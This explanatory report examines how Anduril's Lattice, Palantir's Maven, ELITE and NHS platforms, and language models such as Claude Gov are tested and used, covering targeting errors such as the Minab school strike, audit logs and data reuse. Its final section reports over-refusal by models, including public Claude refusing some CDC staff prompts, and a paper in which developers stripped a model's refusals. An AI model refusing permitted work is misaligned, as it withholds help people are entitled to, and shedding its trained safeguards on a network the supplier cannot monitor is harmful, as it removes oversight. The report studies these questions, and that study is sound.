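| 99% | 96% | 90% |

A system that lets three in ten drones through would pass the four-shot Yuma trial about a quarter of the time. The trial is even weaker evidence than this suggests, because four shots in one week at one range are unlikely to cover much variety in weather, terrain or types of drone.

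Nobody should expect live fire to provide all the evidence, because missiles and target drones are expensive and engineers can also use simulations, earlier tests of the weapon, and tracking exercises in which nobody fires. The four intercepts do show that the whole chain can work, from first detection to a destroyed drone. That is useful to know about new software, and four failures would have been a serious concern.

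The intercepts are almost no evidence about false alarms, because a count of destroyed targets leaves out the birds, balloons and friendly drones that the system might have attacked. To be 95% confident that the system would wrongly attack fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless objects, testers would have to show it about 30,000 of them without it making a mistake. They could do this cheaply by having the software monitor ordinary air traffic with the weapons disconnected and recording which objects it recommended attacking.

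Lattice has had more tests since then. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) covers a September exercise at Yuma that used the platform, and includes a photograph of a pile of parts from drones that participants brought down. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of drones that escaped.

### When a new sensor arrives in hours

Quick integration has a safety benefit. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, says in *Anduril's Lattice chosen as US Army's counter‑UAS fire control platform* (Singsit, 2025) that the Army can't wait a year to add a new sensor or weapon. If an enemy starts flying drones that the current radar can't detect, soldiers may die during that year.

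But connecting a sensor shows only that the software can read its data. The probability of stopping a drone is a product of several steps:

$$P(\text{stop}) = P(\text{detect})\times P(\text{classify correctly})\times P(\text{track})\times P(\text{hit}),$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A new sensor can change the first three, and a new weapon changes the last. Suppose each step works 95% of the time, which gives 81% overall. If a new camera reduces correct classification to 80%, the overall rate drops to 69%. Four shots would be very unlikely to reveal the change, since the first system would get four out of four 44% of the time and the second 22%.

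Testing every combination in live fire is impractical. Ten sensors and five weapons make 50 pairs, and 36 successful shots for each pair would total 1,800. A better method would be for the Army to require every sensor to report a drone's position to within a certain distance and at least a certain number of times per second, then test each weapon with tracks that barely meet those limits. When adding a new sensor that met them, the Army could rely on the weapon's earlier results.

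This works well for position and timing but less well for learned classifiers, because their limits are hard to specify. Each new camera therefore still needs its own labelled images, including many of harmless objects. It is unclear whether the four intercepts at Yuma used the newly added equipment.

Buying Lattice has also become faster. The $87 million order was the first under an Army agreement worth up to $20 billion over ten years. Steckman, by then Anduril's president, compared it to an ordering guide open to any federal buyer. The agreement sets prices and terms in advance, but each buyer still has to find out whether the software suits its mission.

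### The Army's security memorandum

Lattice also underpins Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In July 2025, Anduril won a $100 million contract for a prototype, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), the Army considered the technical risk low and saw the prototype as a larger-scale continuation of Anduril's earlier work.

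Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorising the system, described the prototype very differently in an internal Army memorandum of 5 September 2025. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorised user could open any application or data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log what they did.

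The prototype also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting, undetectable access, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes the memorandum's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

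Anduril replied that the memorandum was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement and the memorandum could both be correct, because a sound core product is still unsafe if the customer's version gives every user access to everything. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the review had helped the Army prioritise and reduce the risks. The Army also said it had mitigated several of them, according to Pomerleau.

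The memorandum concerned security, so it isn't evidence that Lattice misidentifies targets. But missing logs are a serious weakness in a system that helps people decide where to fire, because if someone relabelled a friendly vehicle as hostile, by mistake or on purpose, investigators might never find out who did it. Soldiers were using the network with real artillery at about this time. Anduril reported in late September that they had fired 26 live howitzer missions at Fort Carson, Colorado, and that crews using its software could fire within seconds.

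The Army's checks seem to have improved. Officials cited in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) say every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before use. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the network's defences alongside the tests.

According to GAO, an Army evaluation of a test in January and February 2026 found the communications links resilient but noted that testers had not pushed them to their limits. The evaluators left simulated enemy disruption and a vulnerability review to later events.

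In July, after a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, the Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale". Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division had tried it, called it "functional but not optimized" (Army Times, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). In October the Army awarded Anduril up to $1.8 billion over five years to supply more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Chiulli had moved to the Defense Department by March 2026 and spoke in support of the $20 billion agreement. This suggests that Chiulli, who wrote the memorandum, no longer saw its findings as a reason to hold back.

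### Boats that stopped and drones that lost their way

In May 2025, more than a dozen unmanned Navy boats running Lattice went idle during an exercise because they had not followed their instructions. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces part of a *Wall Street Journal* report from that November, which says crews worked until 9 a.m. the next day to tow the boats ashore. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration. They also accused Anduril's representatives of misleading the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

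Going idle was probably a reasonable response for a malfunctioning boat in a peacetime exercise, where the main danger is hitting somebody, but in a battle a motionless boat is an easy target. The safest response to a failure depends on the mission, as it did with Ariane 5's instruction to shut down after an error.

The other reported failures concern Anduril's aircraft more than Lattice. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes two crashes of the company's Altius drone during tests in November 2025, including an 8,000-foot nosedive. Ukrainian personnel were frustrated with Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone, which struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment on how the company's equipment had performed.

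A newer model, Ghost X, spun out of control near soldiers in Germany. Mid Bay News reports that Anduril blamed a rotor fault, which it has since repaired, and that Army officials thought the drone did well overall but needed better power management in extreme cold.

Anduril called the incidents "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests. Its spokesperson told Reuters that Altius drones had logged more than 2,000 hours, but she didn't give a success rate (DroneXL, 2025). In a blog post, the company also acknowledged test failures in Altius, Ghost and Lattice, and argued that they were an unavoidable part of development. This is a fair defence of crashes on a test range, where engineers want to find faults before soldiers do, but it is much weaker for Ukraine, where soldiers discovered the jamming problem in combat. There is no comparable public account of what Anduril changed in the Navy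 boats' software.

### What the border record can support

Years of service on the border are good evidence that the towers' masts, solar panels and computers can survive outdoors, and GAO's findings on availability and data transmission support this. An army guarding a desert base could reasonably count this in Lattice's favour, but it should be more careful about other climates. When CBP wanted a tower for the Great Lakes, it arranged a demonstration of a maritime version built for the cold.

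The network uptime record is also useful, but only for places where nobody is seriously trying to disrupt the network. Smugglers may avoid or damage a tower, but they seldom have an army's jamming equipment. Ghost's trouble in Ukraine shows how much jamming can matter.

Lattice's record on the border can't show how well it tells a hostile drone from a friendly one, because the towers have mostly looked for people and vehicles. It also can't show how reliably operators reject a bad track when they have only seconds to decide, because Border Patrol agents can usually check a track in person.

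CBP could make the border record much more valuable to the Army by saving its drone tracks and recording what each drone turned out to be. The Army could then test Lattice's classifier on those tracks without live fire. If CBP's sensors still detect about 148 drones a day near the Mexican border, that is roughly 54,000 a year, including harmless drones and some of the government's own.

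## Palantir's software in war, policing, immigration and health care

Unlike Anduril's Lattice, which moved from the border towards combat, Palantir's software has mostly spread from counterterrorism into policing, immigration and hospitals, while the company's military business kept growing. A London hospital and a US military headquarters have separate installations with separate data, and often different products, although people often speak of "Palantir" as one system holding all its customers' data.

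### What the products share

Gotham and Foundry both use the Ontology to turn data into objects, and have detailed permissions and audit records. Gotham adds tools for investigators, such as maps, timelines and charts that link people to phones and cars. Foundry is better suited to cleaning data and building applications for daily operations. The Maven Smart System is a military programme rather than a third product like these. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as software that the US government owns and Palantir developed. It now also includes language models.

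A product's mission is hard to infer from its name. ICE investigators used FALCON, a system based on Palantir's Gotham, until late 2022, according to an internal Palantir wiki page reproduced in full in 404 Media's *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database*. Palantir's newer immigration work draws on Foundry, as does its work for the NHS. ICE's new tools may therefore share more code with a hospital's than with FALCON.

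Each customer's version differs in the objects it describes, the data it connects, the scores it calculates and the actions that follow. The table compares four uses.

| | Maven in the Iran war | German police analysis | ELITE, used by ICE | NHS Federated Data Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original purpose of the data | Intelligence and surveillance | Police work, including reports from victims and witnesses | Health cover, immigration files and other government business | Patient care |
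| What a score or ranking means | How likely an object is to be of a certain type, or how important a target is | Usually no score; the output is links between records | How likely a person is to live at an address | Clinical priority, or a forecast such as when a bed will be free |
| Who decides | A commander or someone with delegated authority | A police officer, within legal limits | An ICE officer or supervisor | Clinicians and hospital managers |
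| Remedy for an error | A military inquiry | Courts and data protection authorities | Mostly courts, after an arrest | Correction of the record, complaint, regulator, courts |
| Published evaluation | Accuracy figures in the press | A security review of the code | None apparent | NHS England's own results |

### Maven's growing list of jobs

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software label objects in drone video. Google, an early contractor, chose not to renew its contract after employees protested. Maven now does much more than label objects. Terrill lists intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps among its inputs. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons to attack them.

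Maven is also used for paperwork, and the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August 2026 training summit. The service's licence then covered only certain commands and a single secret network. An agreement that began on 1 October opened Maven to every Marine command, including the reserves, on any suitable network.

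A Marine who files a report and an officer who approves a strike may now have accounts on the same system. If thousands of Marines filed reports without trouble, that would be good evidence that the network stays up and the permissions work, but almost no evidence of whether Maven picks the right building.

The amount of human judgement also depends on the customer. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports conversations with Palantir staff in May 2026. Polly Scully, who leads the company's UK defence work, said that a human stays in the loop and that the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. Another representative described a message going straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, after which the pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The "human in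 the loop" can therefore be an analyst with a day to study a site or a pilot who only confirms an engagement. The pilot can refuse, but can't check from the cockpit whether a building's use has changed since somebody added it to a database.

### How accurate is Maven?

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are old. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed that it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The models have probably improved a good deal since then. The figures also combine different kinds of error, so they don't show how often Maven labelled something harmless as a weapon. The drop in bad conditions is more informative than the average because it shows how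 much accuracy depends on where and when the images were taken.

Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is one developer's experience with other equipment, but software trained mostly on uncamouflaged objects would likely have this problem.

All these figures measure object recognition in images. They don't measure the quality of the target database, the ranking of targets or the choice of weapon, any of which can go badly wrong in a war even when every image is labelled correctly.

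According to Defense Department officials whom Terrill cites, the US used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. Many teams worked in parallel, and planners had probably prepared some of the targets before the war, so people may have spent more than three minutes on each. But at this scale even a very low error rate can produce mistakes, as it can in a search of a very large face gallery. If one approved target in 1,000 is wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike among 2,000 is 86%. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the chance is 18%. If software lets a military strike ten times as many targets in the same period, the error rate has to fall to a tenth of its previous level to keep the expected number of wrong strikes the same.

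### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that investigates civilian harm, has identified by name at least 157 people who died there, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, a figure the local prosecutor later revised to 156. Weapons experts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile.

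The missiles seem to have hit their intended target. A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That rules out a stray missile aimed at the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, but leaves open why someone chose the school.

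According to a March report in The New York Times, quoted by Airwars, the US military inquiry's preliminary findings were that officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school building had once belonged to the naval base beside it. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, so the data was about a decade out of date. Reuters found a local business listing for the school, photographs of pupils on its website, and playground markings visible from space.

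At least one US analyst noted in 2019 that the site was a school, according to The Decoder, which drew on reporting by the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg. The targeting staff never saw the note because the systems involved were not connected. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both the old target database and its long-delayed replacement, did not directly address the reported flaws and pointed instead to the thorough work of its analysts.

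An official quoted by KEYT, a California television station, said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. CENTCOM received the findings of an independent investigation in April, but the military wanted to examine the matter further.

The public findings do not show whether Maven displayed the school as a target, ranked it or suggested a weapon for it, or what the person who approved the strike saw on the screen. CENTCOM declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had a role, citing the investigation. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on unnamed sources and says the early speculation about AI was wrong. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the strike with two earlier US attacks in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified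 civilians in 2021.

The evidence so far is consistent with human error, since an out-of-date record can mislead even an officer with a paper map. But human error and software error are hard to separate here, because the main purpose of a data-fusion platform is to bring scattered records together. If Maven included this target, investigators should ask whether the officers could see when anyone had last checked it. If the 2019 note was in a system that Maven couldn't reach, critics of these platforms should acknowledge that the strike is also an argument for connecting more systems.

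Some targeting experts make that argument, according to The Decoder. They want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. A simpler safeguard would be to block approval of a fixed target until someone has examined a recent image of it. Palantir's submission criteria, which the airline in an earlier example uses to control changes of aircraft, seem well suited to this. The rule would not need AI, but officers would have to be prevented from bypassing it by ticking a box.

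The law may also come to require such checks. Just Security has examined how the law of war protects civilians when a strike relies on inaccurate intelligence. In general, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and an honest mistake is not automatically a war crime. What is feasible depends partly on the tools available. A check that would have taken an analyst two hours in 2003 may now take a computer a second, which makes omitting it harder to excuse.

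The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report is not binding. The White House rejected the report and said only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

Families have received little from the US military's own investigation. Admiral Bradley Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, told Congress in May that the Minab incident "correlated" with a US strike, but would not accept responsibility while the investigation continued. By October, the United States had not officially acknowledged any civilian deaths there. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold its report until after the November elections.

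### Police data analysis in Germany

German police arguments about Palantir have mostly been about what the police may do with data they already have. Police in the state of Hesse have used hessenDATA, a platform based on Gotham, since 2017. It searches several police databases at once and shows links between people, addresses, phones and events. An officer decides what to do with a link, and the platform does not normally score how dangerous a person is.

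On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Hesse's legal basis for this was unconstitutional, as was a similar law in Hamburg, where police had not yet started using such a system. The Berlin-based Society for Civil Rights (GFF) had coordinated the complaints.

The ruling builds on purpose limitation, the principle that an authority may use personal data only for the purpose for which the law allowed it to collect them, unless another law justifies a change. In a 2016 judgment on the Federal Criminal Police Office, the court had ruled that such a change depends on whether the authority could lawfully collect the data again for the new purpose by comparably intrusive means.

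Suppose police tap a phone to find a kidnapper and overhear something about a stolen bicycle. They couldn't have tapped a phone to investigate a bicycle theft, so the test bars them from using the recording for it. If they overhear plans for a second kidnapping, they can use the recording as long as it gives them a concrete lead, even if the danger isn't as definite as the law required for the original tap. The court set stricter conditions for recordings from inside homes and data from secret searches of computers. These may be used for a new purpose only if the new case also involves the degree of danger that would justify collecting them that way.

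The 2023 judgment added that satisfying this test is not enough when software combines large amounts of data. The analysis is an intrusion in its own right because it can reveal something that none of the original records contained. For example, a witness statement, a parking ticket and a phone number can together reveal someone's friends and habits. Police need stronger reasons the more data they may include and the more freely the software may search for patterns. If the law does not tightly limit the data and methods, police may use such analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as life and liberty, and only when there is a sufficiently specific danger.

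Hesse and Hamburg had allowed analysis to prevent serious crimes in general, without requiring a specific danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision at once. It let Hesse continue under restrictions until the end of September 2023, because police there were using the platform thousands of times a year.

The judges accepted that police who face incompatible databases and little time may need automated analysis to prevent serious crimes. But they worried about people who appear in police files only because they reported a burglary or saw an accident. A wrong or misleading link could lead police to investigate such a person, who might never learn why.

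The court also distinguished simple searches from systems that learn patterns by themselves, which can be hard for anyone to check. Its approach fits the problem of changing missions rather well because the court considers separately where the data came from, what the software does with them and how serious the new purpose is. Permission for one combination therefore doesn't automatically cover another.

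Hesse passed a revised law in July 2023 that ties the data police may combine to the seriousness of the case. North Rhine-Westphalia uses a Palantir system called DAR. Bavaria gave its version, VeRA, its own legal basis in 2024, after the police had already tested it on real people's data over the objections of the state's data protection commissioner. Baden-Württemberg signed a contract with Palantir in March 2025 but did not change its police law to allow the analysis until that November. In both states, legal approval looked like the last step of a purchase, although the court's test is meant to settle what the police may do before they choose how to do it.

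GFF challenged North Rhine-Westphalia's police law in October 2022, before the ruling, and has since challenged Hesse's revised law and Bavaria's. It filed the Bavarian complaint in July 2025, arguing among other things that the law lets police include too many people who have done nothing suspicious.

Bavaria commissioned an independent evaluation from the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, which examined the source code and reported in 2023 that it had found no hidden back doors. That answers a serious worry about relying on an American company, and the result should largely carry over to other states that run the same version. The evaluation didn't measure how many of the software's links are wrong or how often police visit someone because of a wrong link. German states could publish how often such visits happen without revealing investigative secrets.

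### ICE's change of mission

Palantir's internal wiki openly describes how the mission of its work for ICE changed. Since 2010, the company had worked mainly for Homeland Security Investigations, the branch that pursues drug and human traffickers and child abusers. By early 2025, its only contract there was for a case-management system. That March, ICE asked for help across the whole agency, after a new emphasis on deportation and what the wiki calls a "clear failure" of custom-built alternatives. Palantir acknowledged that this meant supporting work "substantially distinct from our historical scope", including that of the branch that arrests and deports people.

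ICE expanded the work on thin evidence, ordering about six more months of it based on a prototype that it and Palantir had built in three weeks. The wiki describes three projects, which were to help officers choose whom to arrest, track people who leave voluntarily, and plan detention and transport. ICE calls the resulting system ImmigrationOS in its procurement document.

FALCON had almost 3,700 active users when ICE retired it, which the wiki cites as a sign of what investigators lost. That is decent evidence that the software was useful to investigators, who have months to build a case against a trafficking network and must satisfy a prosecutor at the end. It is no evidence that an arrest team could use the software to find out whether a certain person is sleeping at a certain address this week.

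Palantir argues that better data will make enforcement fairer, and in some cases it could. If a judge halts a deportation and the record changes within minutes, officers are less likely to arrest that person by mistake. The wiki says the prototype was meant to include changes in a person's favour as well as against. In it, Palantir also acknowledges that "there will be failures in the removal operations process", that many risks are outside its control and that technology is no panacea. A Palantir spokeswoman told 404 Media that she hoped the leaked page showed the company's careful consideration. ICE did not respond.

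Laura Rivera, a lawyer at Just Futures Law, said that Palantir's language about fair treatment "inverts the reality". She cited, among other examples, a Maryland father whom the government deported even though courts had decided he could stay. Accurate data alone would not have prevented his deportation, because officials also had to act on it.

### The address score in ELITE

ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, became public in January 2026, when 404 Media reported on its user guide and on an ICE officer's testimony in Oregon. The tool shows people whom ICE might deport as pins on a map. Clicking a pin opens a file on the person, with a confidence score for their address. Some of the addresses reportedly come from the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.

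The score is supposed to show how likely it is that the person lives at the address, and reportedly depends on where the address came from and how recent it is. It doesn't measure whether the person is dangerous or whether the government has the right to deport them. An officer who sees "90" beside a photograph could easily think it means more than that.

Even a perfectly calibrated score can encourage mistakes. The officer in Oregon described looking for areas with many pins rather than a single address with a low score. Suppose a team can visit either a house where one person's address has a score of 90% or a block of flats with 20 people at 30% each. It can expect 0.9 correct addresses at the house and six at the block, so a team that wants arrests will choose the block. But it can also expect 14 wrong addresses there, compared with 0.1 at the house. That is 2.3 wrong addresses for each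 correct one, about 21 times the ratio at the house.

A wrong address does little harm if officers check the name on the lease from their desks. It does more if they knock on doors and question whoever answers, or scan strangers' faces with Mobile Fortify, a second system that makes its own errors.

ICE could easily test the score by recording whether the person it was looking for lived at each address officers visited, then checking whether addresses with a score of 70% are correct 70% of the time. It appears to have published no such test. Counting arrests wouldn't be a substitute, because officers can arrest someone other than the person they came for.

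In July 2025 the Associated Press reported an agreement that gave ICE access to the personal details of Medicaid's 79 million members. A group of states sued, and Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco temporarily stopped ICE from using data from those states. In December 2025 he allowed ICE to use basic details such as addresses, because federal law clearly permitted agencies to share them. He did not allow it to use more sensitive health information.

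People give Medicaid their addresses to get health cover, and they have a legal duty to be truthful. In the American case, it was enough that a statute allowed the transfer. Under the German court's test, the government would have to show that it could have demanded the same information from the same people for deportation, and that the new purpose was important enough for each kind of case. It might succeed for someone convicted of a violent crime, but it would have more trouble with a whole population of patients.

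Doctors and states also worry that immigrants will stay away from clinics or give false addresses. If they do, the new use of the data will make it less reliable for its original mission, and eventually for ICE as well.

Most people with a wrong entry will discover it only when officers arrive, and they have few ways to correct it. The Privacy Act, the main US law on government records about individuals, gives only citizens and permanent residents the right to see and correct their records, which excludes many of the people on ELITE's map. Agencies can also exempt law enforcement files.

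### The NHS platform

In November 2023 NHS England gave a group of companies led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years for the Federated Data Platform, which is based on Foundry. "Federated" means each hospital trust has its own installation and controls its own patients' data, while NHS England has a separate installation for national planning. Hospitals use the platform to fill operating theatres, manage waiting lists and plan when patients can go home.

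Mistakes in health care usually do less harm than in the other uses compared here, but they can still be serious. A tool that looks for duplicate entries on a waiting list saves a few minutes when it is right. If it wrongly flags a patient and staff remove the entry, someone who needs an operation may wait months before anybody notices. The right threshold for flagging an entry therefore depends on whether staff phone the patient before deleting it. Clinicians decide how urgent each case is and, unlike people affected by a targeting system, patients who have heard nothing can ring the hospital, which is a very effective way to find errors.

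NHS England credits the platform with tens of thousands of additional operations. Such figures largely compare hospitals before and after they began using it. Hospitals also received money and instructions to reduce waiting lists during the same period, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Because trusts have joined at different times, analysts could run a better test by comparing the change at trusts that have just joined with the change over the same months at similar trusts that haven't. This would also help settle Leeds Teaching Hospitals' complaint that some of the new tools would do less than its existing ones.

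Critics mostly worry about where the data might go next. When NHS England first published the contract, it had blacked out about 417 of 586 pages. NHS England says Palantir may process data only on NHS England's instructions and can't use them for the company's own purposes. Patients can't opt out of the platform's use for their own care, but they can ask a hospital to correct their records, and they can complain to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator.

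British experience suggests that agreements between government bodies can be a weaker point than the contract with the supplier. In 2017, years before the platform existed, the NHS's data agency had an agreement to give patients' addresses to the Home Office so that it could trace immigration offenders. The government largely abandoned it in 2018 after objections from doctors, MPs and a migrants' charity. The transfer required only an agreement between two parts of government, without shared software or misconduct by a supplier. A strict rule on the purposes for which the data could be used would have stopped it, whereas a ban on Palantir would not.

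### Who reads the audit log?

Palantir says its access controls and audit logs protect privacy and civil liberties across its government and commercial work. This is a largely fair description of what the software can do. The controls can hide a patient's record from staff who have no reason to see it, and the logs can show who opened it.

These features only help if customers use them, though. An Army review in September 2025 found that the Army's prototype command network, on which Palantir was a partner, did not log its users' actions.

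Someone has to review even a complete log. If each of the Marine Corps' 5,500 monthly users made 20 logged searches in a day, reading all 110,000 entries at one minute each would take about 230 people working eight-hour shifts. If reviewers instead read a random 1%, someone who made five improper searches would have a 95% chance of escaping notice. Reviewers can do much better by looking for warning signs, such as a search with no case number or an officer who looks up a neighbour, but they need to know the work and have permission to ask awkward questions.

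Those people differ from country to country. The German court's 2016 judgment requires an independent authority to check secret surveillance data at least every two years. Every NHS trust has a Caldicott Guardian, a senior staff member responsible for keeping patients' information confidential, and the Information Commissioner can investigate from outside. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security cut most of the staff of its civil rights office in March 2025, the same month ICE expanded its work with Palantir. After the cuts, the software could record searches as before, but a complaint about a search was less likely to reach anyone with the power to act.

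A log is also designed to catch people who break the rules, so it is of little use when the rules are the problem. If ICE allows its officers to search Medicaid addresses, the log will record every such search as authorised. Palantir's permissions could enforce a ban on using health data for deportation, just as they can enforce a ban on nurses reading their neighbours' files, but a legislature, a court or the agency has to impose the ban first.

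If the target in Minab passed through Maven and the military had switched on the right logs, they should show who opened the file, when, and who approved it. They might also show whether the screen displayed a date or a warning. The military controls those logs, and the families in Minab, who have the most reason to read them, have no right to ask for them.

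## Language models from public chatbots to military networks

A large language model is software that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, write documents or, with access to tools, carry out tasks. Maven now includes such models, and US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024.

A public chatbot's supplier decides which requests the chatbot should refuse. When an army adopts the model, somebody has to decide whether to keep those limits.

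### Which safeguards can follow a model

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes three layers of protection on the public version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which includes refusing some requests. Automatic filters check for harmful activity during use and can sometimes intervene. Users also agree to a policy that prohibits uses for which Claude isn't ready. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used separate models called Claude Gov, which keep only part of this protection.

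| Safeguard | Public Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour, including refusals | Part of the model | Part of the model, in a version for national security users |
| Automatic filters | Can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score but cannot intervene |
| Monitoring by the company | Possible | Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores |
| Usage terms | Broad restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically |
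| Power to change the model or shut it off | Anthropic has it | Anthropic loses it on delivery |

Refusals are trained into the model, so they carry over to any network it runs on. Filters are separate software, so a customer can run them, weaken them or leave them out. A classified network removes the supplier's monitoring altogether. On a public service, the supplier can notice a new kind of misuse and respond to it, but on a classified network it learns only what the customer chooses to report and can correct a fault only by delivering a new model. The usage terms still apply there, but Anthropic would probably hear of a breach only if somebody told it.

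A safeguard can also hinder a peaceful mission. In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The order doesn't list the prompts, but a question about a dangerous disease may look much the same whether it comes from an epidemiologist or someone planning an attack. Anthropic worked with the government to adapt the service to the agency's work.

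### The veterans' questions

Soldiers ask about explosives, ambushes and terrorist tactics as part of their job. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to answer such questions. The paper comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for military use.

US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The questions had to be realistic, common and likely to provoke a refusal. The researchers put them to 31 public models and three military ones. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and another language model sorted the replies that contained one into refusals, evasions and admissions of ignorance. When the researchers tried using that language model alone, its safety training interfered,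 and it marked many complete answers as refusals or evasions.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded or left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.1% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |

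The veterans picked questions they expected models to refuse, so these rates are much higher than a soldier would see in ordinary work. If 2% of an officer's questions were of this kind and Nova 2 Lite answered everything else, it would refuse about 2% overall, though the refused questions might be the urgent ones.

Refusal rates also depend on wording and settings. The researchers had three other models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. On these, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 80.5% and DeepSeek R1's to 8.9%. A version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before it answers refused 83.3% of the veterans' own questions, twice as many as the version that answers at once. All the public models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave quite differently.

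EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that public models don't suit soldiers, but it also published an unfavorable result about its own product. EdgeRunner 20B, which is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with extra military training, refused 96.7% of the questions, compared with 97.0% for the original. OpenAI's limits carried over to the new mission almost intact, although EdgeRunner didn't want them.

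People with full access to a model can remove many of its refusals. After EdgeRunner did this to its 20B model, the model answered 69.5% of the 221 questions, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. DeepSeek R1, a public model with no military adaptation, answered 66.7%, but 221 questions are too few to show a clear difference between the two.

### ARMOR 2025

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the rules that soldiers must follow. Its 519 multiple-choice questions are based on the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps training document on rules of engagement, and the military's ethics regulation. The researchers work at Virginia Tech, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for part of the project.

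Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions from the text of individual rules, and people checked that each official answer followed from its source. The researchers tested 21 models without giving them the source text. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored highest, averaging 95.4% across the test's 12 categories, and Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 81.1%. Guessing would score about 33%. Even the stronger models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees than on rules about when to fire.

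A model might find questions easier if a related model wrote them. The researchers tried to limit this effect by dividing the drafting equally among the three model families and giving every question to every model. DeepSeek V3, which wrote none of the questions, scored 94.8%, so any advantage was probably small.

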